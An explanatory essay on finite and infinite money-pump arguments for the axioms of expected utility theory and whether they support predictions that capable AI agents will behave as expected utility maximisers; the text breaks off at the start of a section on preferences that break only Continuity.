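# Finite and infinite money pumps, and which of them could shape an AI agent's preferences

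## Money pumps and the prediction that capable AI will maximise expected utility

A money pump is a set of offers, known to an agent in advance, that leads the agent to act on its own preferences and pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Some AI researchers use the same arguments to predict that a capable enough AI system will choose as if it were maximising expected utility (a probability-weighted average of how much it values each possible result), since any other way of choosing would leave it open to a sure loss. Some money pumps need only a few trades with a few possible results. Others need a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs or an endless series of offers, whereas an AI system learns from a finite amount of experience.

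Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the oldest example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tells it as a story about a university dean and a new professor. Contract A, the professor's current offer, is a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. So the professor pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer contract C again.

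The professor in this story does not know that a second and a third offer are coming, and losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole decision problem from the start. A professor who knew the dean's plan could look ahead, take the first trade and stop at contract C, although other arrangements of the offers lead even an agent with foresight to lose money. The loss can be as small as a penny, so long as the agent pays it for something it could have had for nothing.

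A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee a loss. It exploits the agent's degrees of belief, as a money pump exploits its preferences. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They accept, because they value the two bets at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but they lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

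### Preferences, prospects and utility

Expected utility theory concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which is a prospect with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. This prospect is finite because only finitely many outcomes (here, two) have a positive probability.

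An agent weakly prefers prospect X to prospect Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X if it also does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. Bales, a philosopher who wants to predict what AI systems will do, avoids the question of what a ranking is inside a machine by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. On this reading, an agent prefers X to Y if it is disposed to pick X when choosing between the two.

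A utility function u gives every final outcome a number. If a finite prospect X has outcomes o1, …, on with probabilities p1, …, pn, its expected utility is

EU(X) = p1·u(o1) + p2·u(o2) + … + pn·u(on).

An agent conforms to expected utility theory if there is some function u such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Utility need not be proportional to money. Bales considers a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Someone who needs the £4 for the bus home might give the win a utility of 10, the loss a utility of −12 and no bet a utility of 0. The expected utility of the bet is then −1, so they can turn it down without breaking any rule of expected utility theory.

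A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers. If an agent's utility equals its wealth in dollars, its utility has no upper limit. Suppose instead that the utility of x dollars is x/(x + 1,000,000), where x is at least zero. Then one million dollars has a utility of 0.5 and nine million has a utility of 0.9, but utility never reaches 1, however much money the agent has. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's preferences. Neither operation can make a bounded function unbounded, so boundedness is a property of the preferences rather than of the scale used to represent them.

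### The four axioms

We can derive the function u from four axioms, or rules about preferences, instead of assuming it. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 shows that if an agent's preferences over finite prospects satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, then some utility function represents them.

An agent satisfies Completeness if, given any two prospects, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. This differs from indifference in how the person responds to a small change in one option. Someone who is indifferent should prefer the apple if the orange is made slightly worse, say by charging a penny for it, but someone with what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap may still have no preference.

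Transitivity is the rule that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The professor violates it by having circular preferences, but an agent can also violate it without them. Suppose a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth cares only about taste, and cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. They are indifferent within each pair, but they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. This violates transitivity because they rank one lump at least as high as two, and two at least as high as three, but rank one below three.

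Under Independence, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a mixture of X and any third prospect Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions. Many people's choices break this rule in experiments based on the Allais paradox. In Arbital's simplified version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that gives a 50% chance of getting nothing. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

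Continuity rules out stakes so extreme that no probability can offset them. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Then some gamble between X and Z, with a high enough chance of X, should be better than Y for sure, and some other gamble between them, with a high enough chance of Z, should be worse than Y for sure. Gustafsson's violator prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. (A person who crosses a road to buy the second bar has presumably accepted one.)

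The standard theorem covers only finite prospects. Gustafsson notes that gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes require a further axiom. Suppose an agent compares two endless lists of prospects, X1, X2, X3 and so on and Y1, Y2, Y3 and so on, and ranks each X at least as high as the Y with the same number. The extra axiom requires it to rank a lottery over all the Xs at least as high as the lottery that gives the matching Ys the same probabilities. For a finite number of pairs of finite prospects, this already follows from the four axioms, because one can replace the Ys with Xs one at a time without ever making the lottery worse, but with endless lists the replacing never finishes. An agent can therefore obey all four axioms on every finite prospect, with a bounded or unbounded utility function, while the theorem leaves open how it will rank an infinite gamble.

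### From exploitation to a prediction about AI

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) applied this reasoning to machines. He argued that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or else it is vulnerable to exploitation, by which he meant losing resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, wasting time and energy even if nobody cheats it.

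Omohundro described two kinds of pressure against exploitable habits. Business rivals and competing species can punish only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. But he thought a self-improving AI would examine its own structure, consider "all possible vulnerabilities", and want to remove them wherever that didn't take too many resources.

Yudkowsky's version on Arbital uses dominated strategies, which are plans sure to turn out worse than another available plan. An agent that never follows dominated strategies, he argues, must look from outside as though it had consistent utilities and probabilities. He hedges this more than his critics sometimes allow, saying that his demonstrations are not real proofs and that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He concludes that if people cannot see an advanced machine defeating its own aims, the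 obvious default guess is that it will behave, at least approximately, as an expected utility maximiser.

Bales reconstructs the argument from both writers. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems at least roughly comparable to humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks.

1. For each of the four axioms, an agent that breaks it is exploitable: someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
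2. AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So AGI will satisfy all four axioms and, by the theorem, will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

Gustafsson's book supplies money pumps for three of the axioms and something weaker for Continuity. The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, the more competent ones will survive in the market, and AI will itself help to improve later models. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove it. Bales himself rejects the premise, because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity would outweigh its benefits. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, since a system can act as if it maximises expected utility without containing a utility function or calculating anything with one.

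He also requires the prediction to tell people something useful, which is difficult because any behaviour maximises some utility function if there is enough freedom in describing outcomes. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. It looks like the professor, since it has paid three pennies to end up with the apple it started with. But perhaps it got what it wanted each time, because it most values a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Someone predicting a machine's behaviour can't use that rule so easily, because the machine may care about differences that a rational agent would ignore, so they need some independent knowledge of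 what it values.

The argument is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work in the field, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one answer to why agents should behave like expected utility maximisers. It adds the simpler point that reinforcement learning scores an AI agent's actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. It also notes a serious drawback of the classical picture, which is that it assumes the agent has unlimited computing power.

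### The restriction to finite cases

Gustafsson and Bales use money pumps for different purposes, and the difference matters when the pumps are infinite. Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational. He holds that if a combination of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, the combination is irrational in every situation. He therefore needs only one possible situation, and an infinite gamble that nobody will ever offer might count as one. Bales wants to know what AI systems will do, and a merely possible loss can change a system's behaviour only if it affects the system somehow.

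In two footnotes, Bales limits his discussion to prospects with finitely many outcomes and to finite sequences of decisions, a restriction he calls "appropriate in the context of modelling AGI". He sets aside the puzzles about infinite decisions discussed by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in 2004 and by Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek in 2014. He gives no further argument for the restriction.

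Considering only finite money pumps looks sensible, because every training run ends, and so has every series of trades that anyone has carried out. But if a machine searched through all its possible vulnerabilities, like Omohundro's self-examining system, we would need an argument for why it should stop at the finite ones. Infinite cases also bear on the finite arguments, because critics of money pumps have used endless series of offers to argue that even an agent who just prefers more money to less can end up paying for nothing. If they are right, being exploitable in some possible situation is not evidence of a fault in an agent's preferences. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight avoids this exploitation.

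Limiting the number of decisions also doesn't rule out infinities. A single trade can involve a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs, and a gamble with only two outcomes can have one of infinite value. The candy-bar lover breaks Continuity by refusing the second bar at every risk of death above zero, and no finite set of offers could establish that they would refuse all of them. Even the ordinary pumps make an assumption of this sort, that whenever an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some slightly worse version of A to B. Bales notes that one might deny that a finite system can have such infinitely rich preferences.

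Infinity can enter a money-pump argument at any of the following four places, and closing one of them does not close the rest.

| Where infinity enters | An example |
|---|---|
| The number of choices | Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump |
| The number of possible outcomes | The St Petersburg gamble |
| The size of the payoffs | Bales's AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people |
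| A limit taken over a family of finite cases | Gustafsson's Lexi-Pessimist Pump |

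## Pumps that work with a few trades and a few possible outcomes

Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Completeness all use finite pumps, which have finitely many choices and possible outcomes. The basic versions need at most four offers. They also work against an agent that foresees every offer, unlike the dean's original scheme.

### Why foresight defeats the textbook pump

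An agent chooses myopically if it treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. The professor in the dean's office does this and loses $60.

Now suppose the professor knows about all three offers beforehand and uses backward induction, which means working out what they would choose later before choosing now. At the last offer they would hold contract B, the associate professorship, and would pay a final $20 to return to A, the full professorship. So accepting the middle offer would leave them with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave them with C, the assistant professorship, and only $20 poorer. They prefer C to A, so they would refuse. They therefore accept the opening offer, paying $20 for a contract they prefer, and make no more trades.

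Agents can still be pumped if they compare whole plans without predicting their own later choices, which Gustafsson calls naive choice. A naive professor may decide that B is worth having and accept two swaps to get it. Once they hold B, they would rather pay another $20 for A, so they lose $60, just as the myopic professor did.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearranged the offers so that foresight no longer protects the agent. In their Upfront Money Pump, the professor starts with contract A. The dean announces up to three offers and will leave as soon as the professor accepts one of them:

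1. Pay the dean $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

A professor who refuses all three keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third offer, the professor would take C because they prefer it to A. At the second, they would therefore be choosing between getting B now and getting C at the third offer, and they prefer B. So the first offer is a choice between ending up with B and ending up with A but $20 poorer. The professor was willing to pay $20 to move from B to A, so they pay $20 and end up with A, which they already had.

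The pump works in a single pass. The dean never makes the second or third offer, and the professor never goes round the circle. The same design works for a circle of any size, with one offer for each option.

The payment can also be large. Suppose getting poorer doesn't change the professor's preferences. The dean can then put "C, and pay $40" ahead of the offers above, "B, and pay $60" ahead of that, "A, and pay $80" ahead of that, and so on. The professor prefers each new offer to the one after it, so they accept whichever comes first and never answer the rest. At $20 a step, raising the payment to $1 million takes about 50,000 offers.

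Some critics reply that paying the $20 is sensible, because the professor can't make their later self turn down B and C and so can't be sure of keeping A for free. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because their circularity is the only reason the professor's later self is unreliable.

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a circle, like those of a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three but not between cups that are one lump apart. Gustafsson turns these into a circle by adding small costs. The drinker won't pay for a difference they can't taste, so they prefer one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three for two cents. But they also prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, which completes the circle,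 so the Upfront Money Pump applies. This step assumes that a small cost always breaks a tie. Gustafsson concedes that this assumption is a special case of Transitivity, and offers a second derivation that uses a dominance rule for gambles instead.

### The pump for Independence

Suppose an agent has the simplified Allais preferences. It prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose also that it would still choose the 45% chance if it had to pay a $100 fee to do so.

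The agent holds a ticket that depends on a fair coin. On tails the ticket is worthless, and on heads it becomes a 90% chance of $5 million, so before the toss it amounts to a 45% chance of $5 million. An exploiter announces the following plan:

- Before the toss, the agent can pay $100 to make the exploiter go away, and keep the ticket.
- If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, it gets nothing.
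- If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter offers to swap the 90% chance for $1 million in cash.

After heads, the agent would take the cash. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million, whereas paying gives a 45% chance of $5 million, less $100. The agent prefers the latter and pays. The three possible courses of action give these results:

| What happens | Probability | Pay $100 | Refuse, then swap | Refuse both offers |
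|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the 90% chance comes good | 0.45 | $4,999,900 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Heads, and it does not | 0.05 | −$100 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.50 | −$100 | $0 | $0 |

However the coin lands, the agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

The original Allais paradox needs a different pump because it includes no direct preference between $1 million and the gamble that replaces it. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

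Gustafsson starts such an agent with a coin toss between the two lotteries it likes less. On heads it gets the 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails the three-way lottery. The exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for $100. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the coin to land and then offers, for $200, the lottery the agent prefers to the one it just received. The agent would accept whichever way the coin lands.

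Before the toss, both courses of action give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. They differ only in the fee, so the agent pays $100 without improving its chances. A similar pump works against the preferences in the Ellsberg paradox, where people favour bets with known odds over bets with unknown ones.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a slightly stronger form of Independence, which also rules out preferring $1 million to the 90% chance but being indifferent between them when a coin toss comes first. Gustafsson reduces this case to the earlier one by lowering the $1 million slightly, but not enough to make it worse than the 90% chance. A coin toss for the smaller sum is worse than a toss for the full million, and so, by Transitivity, worse than a toss for the 90% chance. The agent's preference therefore reverses when the coin toss comes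 first, and the pump in the table applies.

### What the arguments assume

Gustafsson lists the premises of each argument. The pumps for circular preferences and for Independence share these:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Any strict preference is strong enough to survive some small cost.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
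- The past doesn't matter. Which choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability.
- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them.

Some of the arguments need more than this:

| Argument | Further premises |
|---|---|
| Against circular preferences | None |
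| For Transitivity | Completeness, and either that small costs break ties or a dominance rule for gambles |
| For Independence, against reversed preferences | None |
| For Independence, in the form the theorem needs | Completeness, Transitivity, and that making one possible prize worse makes a lottery worse |
| For Completeness | A rule of caution, and that small costs on either side leave a preferential gap open (this replaces the premise about strict preferences) |

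The premise about small costs could fail for an agent that cares only about discrete things, such as whole cents. Gustafsson suggests charging such an agent a small chance of losing a cent. The exploiter then gets the cent only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

Mark Machina gives an example against the premise that the past doesn't matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than simply pick. The coin comes up for Abigail, and the mother now prefers giving the treat to her. The treat and the children are the same as before, so the mother's preference seems to depend on the past. Gustafsson replies that fairness is part of the outcome. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her, so the mother only has to compare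 the outcomes still open to her. The reply seems right about the mother, but it keeps the premise by putting more into the description of an outcome. Gustafsson then has to limit what a description can include, or the professor could avoid the pump in the same way.

Backward induction requires the professor to predict what they would do at the third offer, which they could reach only by making two choices that are irrational according to the theory. A well-known objection is that someone who has just chosen irrationally twice has little reason to expect to choose rationally the third time. An earlier pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats offers that the agent refuses, also fails if the professor expects one mistake to lead to others.

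In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the deal, so a proof by contradiction can use a weaker assumption. Suppose the professor could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. They would still be rational there and would take C. Foreseeing this at the second offer, they would have to take B, so refusing it was irrational. The professor therefore can't reach the third offer rationally. Next suppose they could reach the second offer rationally. They would have to take B, since they can't rationally go on to the third. Foreseeing this at the first offer, they would have to pay the $20, so refusing to pay was irrational. The professor must therefore pay at the first offer. The proof doesn't depend on how they would behave after a mistake.

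Johanna Thoma objects that the arguments combine two standards of rationality. Backward induction suits an agent that always aims for the best prospect still open to it. Criticising a choice because a better plan was available at the start suits an agent that aims for the best prospect it had at the start. In the Independence pump these aims conflict once the coin lands heads, because the agent now prefers the cash, but planning to keep the 90% chance was best by its original preferences. Gustafsson answers that we can accept both standards, because they never conflict for an agent that obeys expected utility theory, and any agent for which they do conflict is irrational. This will persuade people who already find both standards compelling. Someone who accepts only the first standard can say that the agent did the best it could at every point, including when it paid the $100.

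Arif Ahmed proposes that an agent should, where possible, avoid any option that could lead to a result it would never have picked from the full list of plans. The professor would never pick "A, and pay $20" from a list that includes A for free, so they refuse the first offer. Gustafsson thinks the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, but he also designs a pump for it. The professor starts with an equal chance of A, B or C, and the dean asks for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to swap the contract they drew for the one they prefer to it. Whichever contract they drew, they will accept the swap if they still prefer the other contract after paying $40. So the professor's choice is between losing $20 and losing $40, with equal chances of the three contracts either way. They would have picked neither result from the full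 list, so Ahmed's rule can't exclude either, and they pay the $20.

### Resolute choice

A resolute professor decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump. At the third offer they keep A, although without the plan they would prefer to take C, and so they lose nothing. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how an agent might stick to such a plan, and he rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

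On the simplest account, the professor chooses against their own preference. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes already include everything the professor cares about, so if they still prefer C, all things considered, keeping A is irrational. David Gauthier, who defends this kind of resolve, would point out that the professor does better by following the plan than if they had never adopted it, which would have cost them $20. But Gustafsson notes that by the third offer the alternative to keeping A is C, which the professor prefers, and no longer the $20 loss.

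The professor could instead change their preferences when they adopt the plan, so that they come to prefer A to C. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, since an agent that has to give up its preferences to avoid a loss seems to have "learned the lesson". Or the professor could bind themselves, so that they are no longer able to accept the later offers. He objects that this adds an option that the original set-up didn't contain. The dean could allow the option but charge so much for it that the professor would rather pay the $20. (Binding plays a larger part in the debate about endless series of offers.)

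In other accounts, the professor cares about the plan itself, or about not being pumped, and so prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it". Some writers treat this as a preference about one's preferences, but Gustafsson says it belongs in the description of the outcomes, with everything else the agent cares about. He argues that it is irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake, because whatever reason the professor had for adopting the plan no longer applies at the third offer, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

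In the sixth, more modest account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This can't help the professor, who prefers C, but it matters for Completeness.

Most of these replies concern what is rational, so they matter less for predicting what an AI system will do. A system that keeps to its plans avoids the $20 loss whether or not its reasons are good. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales reads them, it isn't even clear that such a system acts against its preferences. It takes C over A when it meets the two options without a plan, and A over C when it has a plan to refuse, which is an ordinary disposition that depends on history. The reply about changing one's preferences is also incomplete, because a system could drop its circular preferences for the length of a deal and return to them afterwards. It would lose nothing, and its one-off choices would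 still be circular.

Resolve helps an agent only if it knows which offers are coming, because otherwise it can't make a good plan. If each offer is a surprise, the professor has no plan to stick to, and even the dean's original scheme works. Gustafsson wouldn't call the professor irrational for this, but the professor still ends up worse off.

### The dispute over Completeness

The simplest pump against incomplete preferences, which Gustafsson takes from Ruth Chang, has only two offers. Someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange starts with the apple. They can swap it for the orange, and can then pay a cent to swap the orange back for the apple. The gap remains even when the apple comes with a cent less, so neither swap goes against their preferences, and they may end up with the apple they started with and a cent poorer. But they don't have to make both swaps. They might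 stop at the orange, in which case the exploiter has only traded one fruit for another.

Gustafsson first argues that a rational agent would refuse the first swap. His rule is roughly that an agent should keep what it has if moving on could leave it with a worse version of the same thing and could not lead to anything it prefers to that worse version. His argument for the rule starts from the claim that making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational. It can't be the second, because the free apple is no longer on offer by then and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. So it must be the first. This holds even for an agent that would have stopped at the orange, because whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

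A cautious agent escapes Chang's pump, but Gustafsson has another one that turns this caution against it. The agent again starts with the apple, and the exploiter leaves as soon as it accepts an offer:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay two cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse, since it has no preference between the apple and the orange less a cent. So at the third offer, refusing the free orange could leave it with a worse orange and could not lead to anything it prefers to the free one. The cautious agent would take the orange. The second offer is therefore a choice between the apple less two cents and the orange, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost it two cents instead of one and could not lead to anything it prefers,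 so it accepts and pays one cent for its own apple.

This caution is hard to accept in an agent that controls its own later choices. At the third offer, the agent takes the orange only because it might otherwise pick the worse orange a moment later, but it could just not pick the worse one. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about how confident the agent is in its later choices. He admits that the argument would fail if it were irrational for an agent to depart from its settled way of breaking ties, but he sees nothing irrational in doing so.

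The philosopher Elliott Thornley bases an answer on a policy of this sort. His agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In Gustafsson's pump, it can refuse to pay one cent at the first offer, and then it won't pay two cents at the second. It can take the free orange at the third offer. If it refuses that too, it won't accept an orange less a cent at the fourth, so it keeps the apple. Once it has refused to pay the first cent, it therefore ends up with a free apple or a free orange.

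Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. Y and Z can't both be worse than X, because the agent would then have chosen X. So if the policy excludes Y for being worse than X, Z is not worse than X. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, since Z would then be worse than X by Transitivity. It can therefore choose Z without going against any preference. The professor, by contrast, would act against a preference under the same policy, because after turning down B they would refuse C at the third offer and keep A, even though they prefer C.

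Gustafsson's reply to the modest form of resolute choice applies here. When the agent reaches the fourth offer, the free orange is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer the apple to an orange less a cent. Choosing that orange would make the earlier refusal look foolish, but Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about the choice itself, so on his view rationality doesn't require Thornley's policy. But Thornley needs only the weaker claim that an advanced AI agent could follow the policy and would have good reason to, since it has no downside and prevents the loss. Thornley has the stronger argument about what AI systems will do.

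Within a single deal, an agent with this policy can choose as if it had a complete ranking of its options, but its choices across several deals may not fit any such ranking. For example, it might take an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple plus a cent on Tuesday. No complete and transitive ranking that values the extra cent allows both choices. The policy's main weakness is that it depends on memory and advance knowledge. An agent that forgets what it turned down yesterday can still lose a cent. An agent that remembers everything but didn't foresee its future options may find, years later, that they are all worse than something it once refused, and then it can't follow the policy.

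Another argument against incomplete preferences needs no money pump. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Independence conflicts with a rule called Negative Dominance if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Under this rule, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

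Suppose someone scores jobs for pay and for prestige, and prefers one option to another only if its expected score is higher on both. One job scores 10 for pay and 0 for prestige, another scores 0 for pay and 10 for prestige, and a third scores 4 on each. A coin toss between the first two has an expected score of 5 on each, so this person prefers the toss to the third job. But they don't prefer either of the first two jobs to the third. This way of choosing satisfies Independence but violates Negative Dominance. Anyone who defends incomplete preferences has to give up one of these principles, which is a theoretical drawback but doesn't involve losing any money.

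Completeness matters to the other axioms too. Gustafsson argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete. But his pumps against circular preferences and reversed preferences in the Independence case don't rely on Completeness. If Thornley is right, those two patterns remain exploitable, and an agent that avoids both can still fall well short of maximising expected utility.

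### What follows if the premises hold

If every premise holds, including the caution rule, then for any agent whose preferences over finite prospects violate Completeness, Transitivity or Independence, there is a finite series of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which it would pay for something it could have kept without paying. An agent that maximises expected utility over finite prospects is safe from all such series. The plan it ranks highest at the start remains the best available as the deal unfolds, so it has no need to guard against its own later choices. This holds whether its utility function is bounded or unbounded, so finite pumps give an agent no reason to have one kind of function over the other. The three axioms also don't guarantee that a utility function exists. The theorem needs Continuity as well, and if an agent violates only Continuity, the exploiter can only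 get closer and closer to a sure profit.

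## The Continuity axiom, where the loss is only approached

Gustafsson's candy-bar lover breaks Continuity by refusing any risk of death, however small, for a second bar. Nobody can avoid all risk of death, since even a person eating one candy bar might choke on it. But if the candy-bar lover satisfies Independence, adding the same background risk to both options doesn't change how they rank them. So in practice they choose whichever option has the lower chance of death, and consider the number of candy bars only when the chances are exactly equal.

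An agent can also break Continuity in the opposite direction. Someone who longs to be immortal might prefer even the smallest chance of immortality to an ordinary life with an extra million dollars. If an agent satisfies the other three axioms, these are the only two ways to break Continuity. If the agent were indifferent between the middle option and some gamble, then by Independence it would prefer a gamble with slightly better odds to the middle option, and the middle option to a gamble with slightly worse odds, which is all that Continuity requires.

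### A fixed price for any change in the odds

Gustafsson has a pump for each case. In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the candy-bar lover holds a ticket that gives two bars with probability q and death otherwise. The exploiter offers to exchange the ticket for two guaranteed bars if they pay a penny. The candy-bar lover prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and one bar to the ticket whatever q is, so by Transitivity they pay.

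Bales describes the same pattern. The agent pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and would pay the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on without end. He calls such an agent quasi-exploitable.

In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the exploiter sells a ticket that gives a small chance of the outcome the agent longs for. The immortality seeker would trade the extra million dollars for a ticket with any chance of immortality above zero. The exploiter keeps the money and almost certainly never has to deliver anything. ("Lexi" is short for lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.)

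Both pumps consist of a single choice between two options, each with at most two possible outcomes. Infinity is involved only because the exploiter can make the change in probability as small as they like while keeping the price the same.

### Why this is not a money pump

Suppose the candy-bar lover pays a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. In 999,999 cases out of a million they end up a penny poorer than if they had refused, but in the remaining case the payment saves their life, so the loss isn't guaranteed. It would be guaranteed only if the risk were zero, and then they would refuse to pay, because they prefer two bars to two bars less a penny.

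A single purchase doesn't even look odd. Consider an expected utility maximiser who values each extra dollar equally and thinks death is as bad as losing $10 million. The most they would pay to remove a risk is that risk multiplied by $10 million:

| Risk of death removed | Most they would pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 |
| 1 in a million | $10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent |
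| 1 in a trillion | A thousandth of a cent |

The candy-bar lover pays the penny in every row, and this person pays it in every row but the last. Someone who thought death was as bad as losing $10 billion would pay it in the last row too. For any finite list of risks, someone who put a large enough finite dollar figure on death would make the same purchases as the candy-bar lover, so no finite set of offers can establish that an agent breaks Continuity.

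Gustafsson therefore needs an extra principle, which he calls Limit Unexploitability. It extends the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free. The extended ban also covers any plan that is "arbitrarily likely" to end in such a payment, where the amount is fixed. He admits the extended ban may be less plausible than the original, but still finds it compelling.

The difficulty is in the words "arbitrarily likely". In any one case, the agent has a definite probability, say 99.9999%, of losing money and gaining nothing. If that were enough to make paying irrational, it would also be irrational to spend a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, but most people would think the penny well spent. So the principle has to be that an agent is irrational if it would pay however close that probability is to 100%. The charge of irrationality then rests on an infinite family of offers,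 but an exploiter can make only finitely many of them.

The exploiter also has to be able to produce these low probabilities. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post about ordinary money pumps, objects that arbitrarily low probabilities need not exist, because anyone offering a lottery needs a physical way to generate events with the right probability. The exploiter can still reach very low probabilities, since a thousand coin tosses all land heads about once in 10^301 tries. But any device that has to finish in a fixed time has a smallest probability it can produce. This limit doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that the situation be possible, but it matters for predicting what happens to a real agent.

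An exploiter could still take a lot of money without reaching the limit. Suppose they threaten someone with a one-in-a-billion risk of death, then with a series of further risks, each half as large as the last, and charge $10 to remove each one. After a thousand offers, a person who would pay any sum to reduce their risk of death has paid $10,000 to remove a combined risk of less than two in a billion. Most people would consider this a terrible bargain, but it isn't a sure loss, because each payment removed some risk of death.

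### Preferences that break only Continuity

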